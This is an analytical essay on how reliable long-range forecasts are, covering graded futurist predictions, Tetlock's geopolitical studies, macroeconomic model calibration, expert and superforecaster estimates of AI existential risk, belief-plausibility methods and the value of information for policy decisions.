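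An earlier report from the same project graded 2,092 forecasts. According to the blog post *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, which fits the short-term record on AI.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which includes a famous list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) examined a grading of this list by Richard Albright, who asked eight experts to rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"). Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

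About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of the pervasive use of computers in business and of satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a second list a few pages later that helps clarify it. That list contains 25 "less likely" developments, which Kahn and Wiener put at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the main hundred more than 83%. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, when 45 of them happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from always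 answering 50%.

So Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Muehlhauser thought it hard to say whether 45% is a good hit rate, because nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same hundred items. Kott and Perconti note that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field.

### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a record of forecasts more like today's predictions about AI, so he commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their stories, not for being right about the future. Arb searched only their non-fiction, about a third of it, and graded the predictions it found. Karnofsky reported the results in *The Track Record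 of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those that Arb rated ambiguous or near misses.

| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| Only about what technology could do | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Only difficult ones | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
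| Difficult, about technology, and dated | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He called the overall record "fine", meaning about as good as one would expect from a thoughtful person who did not try very hard. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

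Karnofsky had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and readers had objected that nobody can predict that far ahead. But he published the full data, and Arb offered to pay for corrections.

A harsher grader, working from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found that only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions had come true, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Most of the others on the list had made predictions that were too vague to score, or too few that had come due.

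Much of the gap between "fine" and 3% comes from what the graders counted. The harsher grader threw out any prediction too vague to be wrong and treated a near miss as a miss. Arb had marked as correct some statements that the harsher grader would have discarded, such as one that computers "may well" be used to bring out human creativity. If we add back everything Arb called ambiguous or a near miss and count it as wrong, the three writers' scores drop to 35%, 40% and 28%. These are still far above Kurzweil's 7%, so strictness explains only part of the difference.

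Measured accuracy also depends on whose predictions are graded and how bold they are. Kurzweil's are very bold, and his grades vary widely. An admiring article credited him with 86%, while a strict check of the list it cited gave him 7%. In two other gradings, which Karnofsky cites, the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were true about as often as false, while those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true. At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% with the stricter grader, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. His record shows good judgment about bets, but a funder could not use it to work out what 2050 will be like.

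Karnofsky argued that people should take seriously the idea that this is the most important century if AI forecasts are as good as Asimov's, or even Heinlein's. If half of the striking claims about AI will come true, they do deserve attention, but a funder can't tell from the hit rate which half to act on. For example, a funder who trusted the whole of Kahn and Wiener's list would have backed both business computers, which came into use, and human hibernation, which did not.

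He also expected today's AI forecasters to do better because they put in far more work, survey hundreds of researchers, and state probabilities. The harsher grader replied that probabilities help only if they come from a real understanding of the data. The least accurate futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything, often that exponential growth would continue. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. US life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year.

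### Nuclear weapons and borders

The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The study avoided most of Muehlhauser's complaints because its questions were precise and its forecasters gave probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that the accuracy of experts on politics and economics falls towards chance about five years out. He had also asked a few questions about longer periods, which came due by 2022, and he and his colleagues graded the answers in the 2024 study.

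Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that various borders would change or regions would secede. Some participants were specialists in the subject and the others were well-educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores and the score from always predicting no change.

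| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

(Nearly all these scores are well below 0.25 because most countries were safe bets to stay as they were, so "no change" is the fairer comparison.)

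Specialists clearly beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders, where error also grew about two and a half times as fast per year as on the nuclear questions. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves, shortly after the 50-year mark border forecasts became no better than answering 50%, though this extrapolation is weak evidence because it rests on only three time points.

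They suggested that the subject of the forecasts explains the difference. Specialists understand the engineering behind a bomb well, but nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a country will break up. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

The forecasters' success on nuclear weapons also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The researchers had picked slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance, and they concede that sceptics can attribute the result to easy questions in a calm period.

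The study also tested whether people's probabilities were consistent across time periods. If an event has a 20% chance in every five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the shortest period raised their estimates too little for longer ones. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

In 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave 5% within ten years and generalists 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule. With only one outcome to go on, we cannot know whether they judged the risk well or were lucky. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same probability, about 40%, so knowing which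 group had been more accurate would not have changed anyone's estimate.

### A century and a half of economic data

Economists have much longer records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series on measures such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries, most running from the 1870s to 2020. They used simple statistical models and the first 48 years of each series to forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

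Each forecast was a range that should contain the true value 68% of the time. One of the best models for quantities that tend to return to an average, such as growth, assumes that each year's value partly carries over from the last. In the median series, its ranges contained the true value 70% of the time at ten years, 66% at 25 and 54% at 50. The rates also varied more between series at longer horizons, with the middle half falling between 61% and 80% at ten years and between 28% and 80% at fifty. Lunsford and West judged that no model was well calibrated at fifty years.

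Forecasts 25 years ahead can be honest, but sometimes only if they give a very wide range. A summary of an earlier version, NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, gives a central forecast of 1% for long-term interest rates, with a range from −1.7% to 3.7%. A finance minister would want to plan differently for the two ends of that range.

Using the wrong kind of model reduced accuracy far more than forecasting further ahead did. Some quantities, such as interest rates, can drift for decades without returning to any average. For these, a model that treated each year as an independent draw around a fixed average produced ranges that contained the true value only 13% of the time at ten years and 9% at 25. A model that assumed no change from the latest value produced ranges that contained it 70% and 72% of the time.

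Even 150 years is short for this purpose, because the years after the first 48 hold only four separate 25-year periods or two 50-year periods.

### What carries over to AI

Long-range forecasts about AI are probably overconfident too. Kahn and Wiener studied technology professionally, yet their technology forecasts were right only half as often as they expected. Writing down probabilities makes such errors visible but does not prevent them.

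Specialists can count the inputs to AI, such as chips, electricity and money, much as nuclear specialists could watch for weapons programmes, and the 1967 predictions did best in computing. This is a reason to expect more from long-range forecasts of computing power than from forecasts of how governments will react to it, which look more like the border questions. The blog post *Futurism’s Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on wide reading and not on a count, that futurists have been good at judging what would become feasible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the long-term effects on society. A strategy for AI needs forecasts of timing and social effects at least as much as forecasts of feasibility.

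The calibration of the economic models does not carry over to AI. Those models needed decades of data from a process that stayed roughly the same, while most AI benchmarks last only a few years before systems master them. Nobody knows which kind of model suits AI progress, either. Forecasters disagree about whether its growth will speed up, hold steady or flatten out, and the interest-rate results show how badly a forecast range can fail when the wrong kind of model is used. Tetlock's specialists did well on slow-moving variables, but AI changes quickly.

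*Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) used surveys from 89 countries and found that economic forecasters overreact more to new information when they look further ahead. AI forecasters may do the same. They moved their dates for human-level AI later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. New evidence justified some of that movement, but a planner might reasonably change a ten-year plan less than the forecasters change their median dates.

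None of these gradings covers predictions about the effects of a deliberate action, which are the predictions a strategy needs most. In 1997 one forecaster correctly singled out South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about, but Tetlock did not ask the participants which policies would have stopped the tests.

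## Can estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe be trusted?

Estimates of the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, often called *p(doom)*, differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, that the chance is effectively zero. Anyone deciding how to split money between AI and pandemics needs at least a rough estimate.

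Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They accepted that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and they thought nobody could justify these estimates. Most of their reasons concern whether the estimates are reliable, which matters as much to private funders as to governments.

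### How far the estimates differ

Participants in the XPT estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded the XPT as the best exercise of its kind.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | about 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's probability was eight times the median superforecaster's. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. Across both groups combined, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, a ratio of nearly 400,000, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026). This excludes seven people who answered exactly zero.

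The survey covers 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those researchers with the audience at a Harvard event, who averaged 50.5% before it began. People who go to a meeting about a danger mostly take it seriously already, so the 25% and the 50.5% largely reflect who attended. The questions also differ from the XPT's. One person at the 2026 meeting put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which the XPT's extinction question would not count.

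The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of people asked. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, points to a follow-up in which the researchers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X" and showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Because the follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, we can't tell which mattered more.

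An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), expected the new format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the new format lowered the experts' median by a factor even a hundredth as large as it did the public's, the 3% would become 1 in 200,000.

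### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. The most common is induction from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

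People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. They acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, but it is extreme for AI.

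The next option is deduction, which requires a theory reliable enough to yield the probability. Asteroids are the one existential risk for which they think this works, in combination with induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and impact frequency falls predictably with energy, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Physicists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two gives the probability of a global catastrophe.

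Plentiful data are not enough here without the physics. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths per attack followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths per attack and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the fitted line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope of the line also changed a good deal during the 50 years.

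Even for asteroids, we can reliably estimate only how often a huge one comes our way, not whether we would manage to deflect it. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that to decide whether to prepare for asteroids, we need to know the risk if nobody does anything. That risk is well defined for asteroids but not for AI, because AI poses no risk unless people build it, and the companies that build it try to make it controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. A p(doom) therefore already includes a guess about how much safety work people will do, and two forecasters with the same view of the technology may differ because they guessed differently. To choose a strategy, we need to know how much an action would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

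That leaves subjective probability, which rests on the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at XPT participants' written reasons and found few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, such as that AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe us out by accident, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. Even with a good model, forecasters would still have to guess how likely the model is to be wrong, because they couldn't calculate that from the model itself.

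Their case against induction and deduction is strong, and none of the replies below refutes it. But it shows only that the estimates have weak support, not that they are too high or too low, or that they contain no information.

### Testing long-run beliefs with short-run accuracy

We might trust a forecast whose reasoning we can't check if the forecaster is usually right. The XPT's organisers designed it partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. If the most accurate quarter had mostly given AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and the least accurate quarter 10%, that would have been a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

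Nothing like this appeared. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. (Among the less accurate members of the public whom the institute surveyed for comparison, those who did better on the short-run questions did tend to give lower risks.)

A null result was fairly likely even if skill carries over. Only four of the resolved outcomes concerned AI abilities, and most people did about equally well on many of the others. Scores based on so few questions depend heavily on luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

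A commenter on the tournament's announcement quoted its finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same near future, we can't learn from its arrival which group is right about the distant future. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are likewise little evidence for their 3% estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who wrote up the tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested a less flattering explanation, that people look for confirmation of what they already believe and do so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be tested. The strongest believers in AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Months of debate moved neither side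 much, whereas careful reasoners weighing weak evidence should have converged somewhat.

Participants who gave high probabilities for an AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of AI risk may therefore partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, which four months of reading about AI would not change much.

The organisers found one relationship that might support the lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every risk. They may have understood both sides of the argument better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views are near the middle of the group will predict its answers well without special insight.

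### Why track records barely register rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that an ordinary track record could not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks, however many years we waited. They imagined two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never answers below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts must resolve before we can be 95% sure that F's average score will be better than G's?

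Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. The calculation has three steps.

- The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On the other 99% they are equally good.
- On those rare events G does only slightly worse, because the event usually fails to happen and both gave it a low probability. The average gap is of the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score, which squares errors that are already small. Averaged over all events, the gap is about ε² = 0.0001 with the logarithmic score and ε³ = 0.000001 with the Brier score.
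- Meanwhile luck moves every score up and down, with a variance of about 0.1. The variance of an average over N events is 0.1/N, so the typical error is √(0.1/N).

With the logarithmic score, the typical error shrinks to the size of the gap after 0.1/0.0001² = 10 million events. The error must be well below the gap before anyone can be confident, so Narayanan and Kapoor put the number of events needed at around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. The Brier score needs around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. No forecaster will ever have a record that long. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a systematic tendency to overestimate the risks of rare, extreme events is "simply empirically undetectable".

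The arithmetic is correct for the example, but the conclusion is too strong. F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores differently on the 99% of events where they are equally skilled, and this hides the difference in skill on the rest. If they forecast the same events, their scores on that 99% are identical and cancel out. Recalculated for shared events, the number needed to tell F and G apart is about 100,000 with either score, and only about 1,000 of those events have a probability below 1%.

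An organiser could therefore drop the other 99,000 and ask both forecasters about 1,000 unlikely events. G's forecasts would imply that ten will happen, but only about five would. Someone who exaggerated more would be easier to catch. If they give 1% to events that are really one in a million, then after 300 questions probably none will have happened. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

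So tournaments could detect exaggeration if they asked hundreds of questions about rare events and compared people on the same ones. Most existing track records don't meet these conditions, and the institute's employee conceded in 2023 that researchers had hardly studied the forecasting of low probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the records we have don't show that anyone's p(doom) is reliable. Better records would be of limited help, because someone who is good at estimating the chance of a bank failure or a dam collapse may not be good at estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligent machine.

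Their essay also argues that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens, but barely penalizes an estimate that is somewhat too high, so they reason that an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the range.

A person might think there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. Both scoring rules reward reporting the average, 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, 0.01%, may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. But given these views, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 4%, and the person should use that figure when deciding how much to spend on prevention, so the scoring rules haven't inflated the estimate. The single figure does not show, however, that this person thinks the risk is probably tiny and possibly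 very large.

### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their time among others who agree. In AI safety circles, they wrote, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members worry about existential risk. The XPT organisers reported that 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

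This kind of selection does occur and affects the experts' median more than the superforecasters'. It is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because people who conclude that a danger is serious naturally join the groups that work on it. Seismologists' views on earthquakes would show the same pattern.

They mentioned that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but said they found these less persuasive and declined to discuss them. They argued that high estimates are used to justify restrictions on freedom, so those who want the restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a defensible principle about what governments may do to people, but a lopsided way to estimate the probability. It also doesn't help a foundation choosing between grants, which loses as much from an estimate that is too low as from one that is too high.

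titotal, who is no friend of these estimates and thinks them more likely to confuse than to inform, describes biases in both directions. Suppose we ask a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks 1% would be arrogant, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Modesty has made the answer 700 times too high, and it will do the same for any rare event that people know little about.

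On the other hand, normalcy bias, the habit of expecting tomorrow to be like today, leads people to discount disasters. Splitting a scenario into steps can also make people underestimate the risk. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He counted six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, so the later stages should have had higher chances. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe as if the steps were independent make the same mistake.

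The XPT's short-run results count against Narayanan and Kapoor, since both groups underestimated AI progress and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if we trust any of the estimates, we should trust the superforecasters', because trained forecasters generally beat specialists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the estimate of catastrophe should rise if AI becomes more capable. In May and June 2026, its LEAP panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if by then AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

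If those medians were one person's views, and that person used to give rapid progress a 20% chance, their estimate of the overall risk would have been 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If recent events tripled the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the estimate would rise to 6.8%, which is not quite double. Underestimating AI progress is a good reason to raise a low estimate somewhat, but it explains little of the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters, and even less of the gap between one in a million and 37%. Most of that disagreement must be about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and the benchmarks provide no evidence about that.

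The panel's answers on smaller disasters also suggest that superforecasters are not generally complacent about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and members of the public gave 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance that it will come by 2035. It may therefore be possible to check this forecast within a decade, unlike the ones about extinction.

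### The case for giving numbers anyway

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a product manager at Metaculus argued that everyone who discusses AI policy already makes claims about the future, and that stating them in words rather than numbers hides how much people disagree. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases such as "very unlikely", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to choose policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates" of the risk, and the product manager asked which range they meant.

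The reply also offered an example of how estimates can show where two people disagree. One person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, and another thinks it is 10%. They agree that an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would make them more worried. If one happened, the sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would only move to 10.2%.

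Numerical estimates can also expose inconsistent beliefs. The sceptic's 1% chance of an attack and one-in-a-thousand chance that an attack leads to catastrophe imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, so the sceptic cannot consistently put the total at one in a million. Had the sceptic said "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely after an attack", nobody could have spotted the contradiction. This seems to me the best argument for using numbers in this domain, because it holds even if they are inaccurate.

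The claim that forecasters can handle events without a clear reference class is harder to apply to extinction. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but they had new evidence about troops and diplomacy almost every day, a deadline about a year away, and many past invasions to learn from.

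Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny any of this. They accept that one can put a probability on a unique event, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record. They object to estimates of existential risk. The Metaculus employee wanted to use milestone forecasts to decide whom to believe on that risk, reasoning that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss the danger. So far, the XPT's correlations don't support using milestone forecasts this way.

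A commenter on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident, if the risk is so uncertain, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. That claim also predicts something without precedent, and they have no reference class or tested theory for it either. Their doubts about p(doom) are a reason to distrust the number, but they don't strengthen the case against restrictions.

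### Separating ignorance from chance

A single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. When we roll a familiar die, we know what is on its faces but not which one will come up. With AI, we mostly don't know what is on the faces. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report the two kinds separately, using a branch of mathematics that Glenn Shafer set out in 1976.

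If we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how likely is a star on the next roll? Lohn distinguishes three answers.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence in favour. We know that one side of the six has a star, so the Belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after we remove the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank and the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6.
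- *Probability* is the usual best guess. A third of the sides we have seen have a star, so it is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance. If we looked at the die's hidden sides, the gap would close and all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes an expert's view of AI as three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out I and calculates C/(C + N), which for the die is again 1/3.

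Very different states of mind can then produce the same p(doom). The table shows two that both come to 25%.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nearly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The well-informed expert believes the evidence is complete and mostly points away from catastrophe, while the nearly ignorant one has almost no evidence either way. A funder who hears "25%" from both would want to treat them differently. More research can't change the mind of an expert with no ignorance left, but a little evidence could move the other's estimate almost anywhere. If C rose from 0.001 to 0.002, that estimate would jump from 25% to 40%.

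The example also exposes a weakness, because when ignorance dominates, the rule for handling it determines the probability. The second expert's 25% comes from Lohn's rule of leaving ignorance out. One could just as well split the ignorance evenly between yes and no, which gives 42% for the die and about 50% for the nearly ignorant expert.

The same problem arises when combining several experts' estimates. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, so their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. One standard method discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, giving a Belief of 4.2%. Another treats the contradiction as ignorance,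 giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. These methods also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk mostly read the same arguments. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a form of averaging instead.

Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". They may even be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had far more practice using. But policymakers can use the idea without the arithmetic by also asking an expert how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

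In a follow-up to the XPT, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics also had high confidence that nothing would happen (0.4995) and the concerned group had very little (0.0015). They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Judging by the reasons they gave, Lohn thinks it likelier that their Beliefs differ too. The concerned group pointed to cases where a more intelligent species had driven out a less intelligent one, and the sceptics pointed to how slowly the world usually changes. The researchers asked both groups for probabilities but not for the strength of the evidence on each side, so the answers can't show whether their Beliefs differ.

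## When can weak predictions still guide a decision?

The superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. But a forecast can improve a decision only if some possible result would change that decision, and many decisions would be the same at either figure.

Suppose a government can adopt a policy that costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. If the chance of catastrophe is r, the policy saves 100 × r/2 = 50r units on average, so it is worth adopting when r is above 2%. At 3%, it saves 1.5 units, a net gain of 0.5. At 0.38%, it saves 0.19 units, a net loss of 0.81. An official who thinks the two figures equally likely should use their average, 1.69%. At that risk, the policy saves about 0.85 units, less than it costs, so the official should not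 adopt it.

### What research is worth

If researchers could settle which figure is right before the official decides, half the time they would report 3%, and the official would adopt the policy and gain 0.5 units. The other half they would report 0.38%, and the official would do nothing. The average gain is 0.25 units, compared with nothing if the official decides without the research, so the research is worth up to 0.25 units. Economists call this the *value of information*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce the expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally.

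Real research is less reliable. If it gives the right answer 75% of the time, an official who receives a report of 3% should be 75% confident in it. The average risk is then 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 0.38%, or about 2.35%. This is above the threshold, so the official adopts the policy and gains 0.17 on average. Half of all reports are 3%, so the research is worth about 0.09.

If the research is right only 60% of the time, a report of 3% raises the average risk to 1.95%, just short of the threshold, so the official should ignore it. The research would have to be right about 62% of the time for the report to reach the threshold. Research can therefore be clearly better than chance and still not help with a particular decision.

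Weak strategy research can also leave readers worse off than if they had read nothing, unless they know how weak it is. The formal definition gives only an upper limit on the research's value because it assumes that people use the research well. An official who takes the 60% research at face value, and adopts the policy whenever the report is 3%, loses about 0.01 units on average. If the research is no better than a coin toss, the average loss is 0.08.

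The value of the research also depends on what the policy costs.

| Cost of the policy | Best choice without research | Value of settling the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | adopt | 0 |
| 0.5 | adopt | 0.16 |
| 0.845 | either | 0.33 |
| 1 | do not adopt | 0.25 |
| 2 | do not adopt | 0 |

The policy is worth adopting under both estimates if it costs 0.1, and under neither if it costs 2. In both cases, the official can decide without learning which estimate is right. Research is most valuable when the decision is close. In 2019, Rozendal and colleagues inferred from the field's ignorance about strategy that there was valuable information to gain. That inference also requires a decision close enough for the information to change it.

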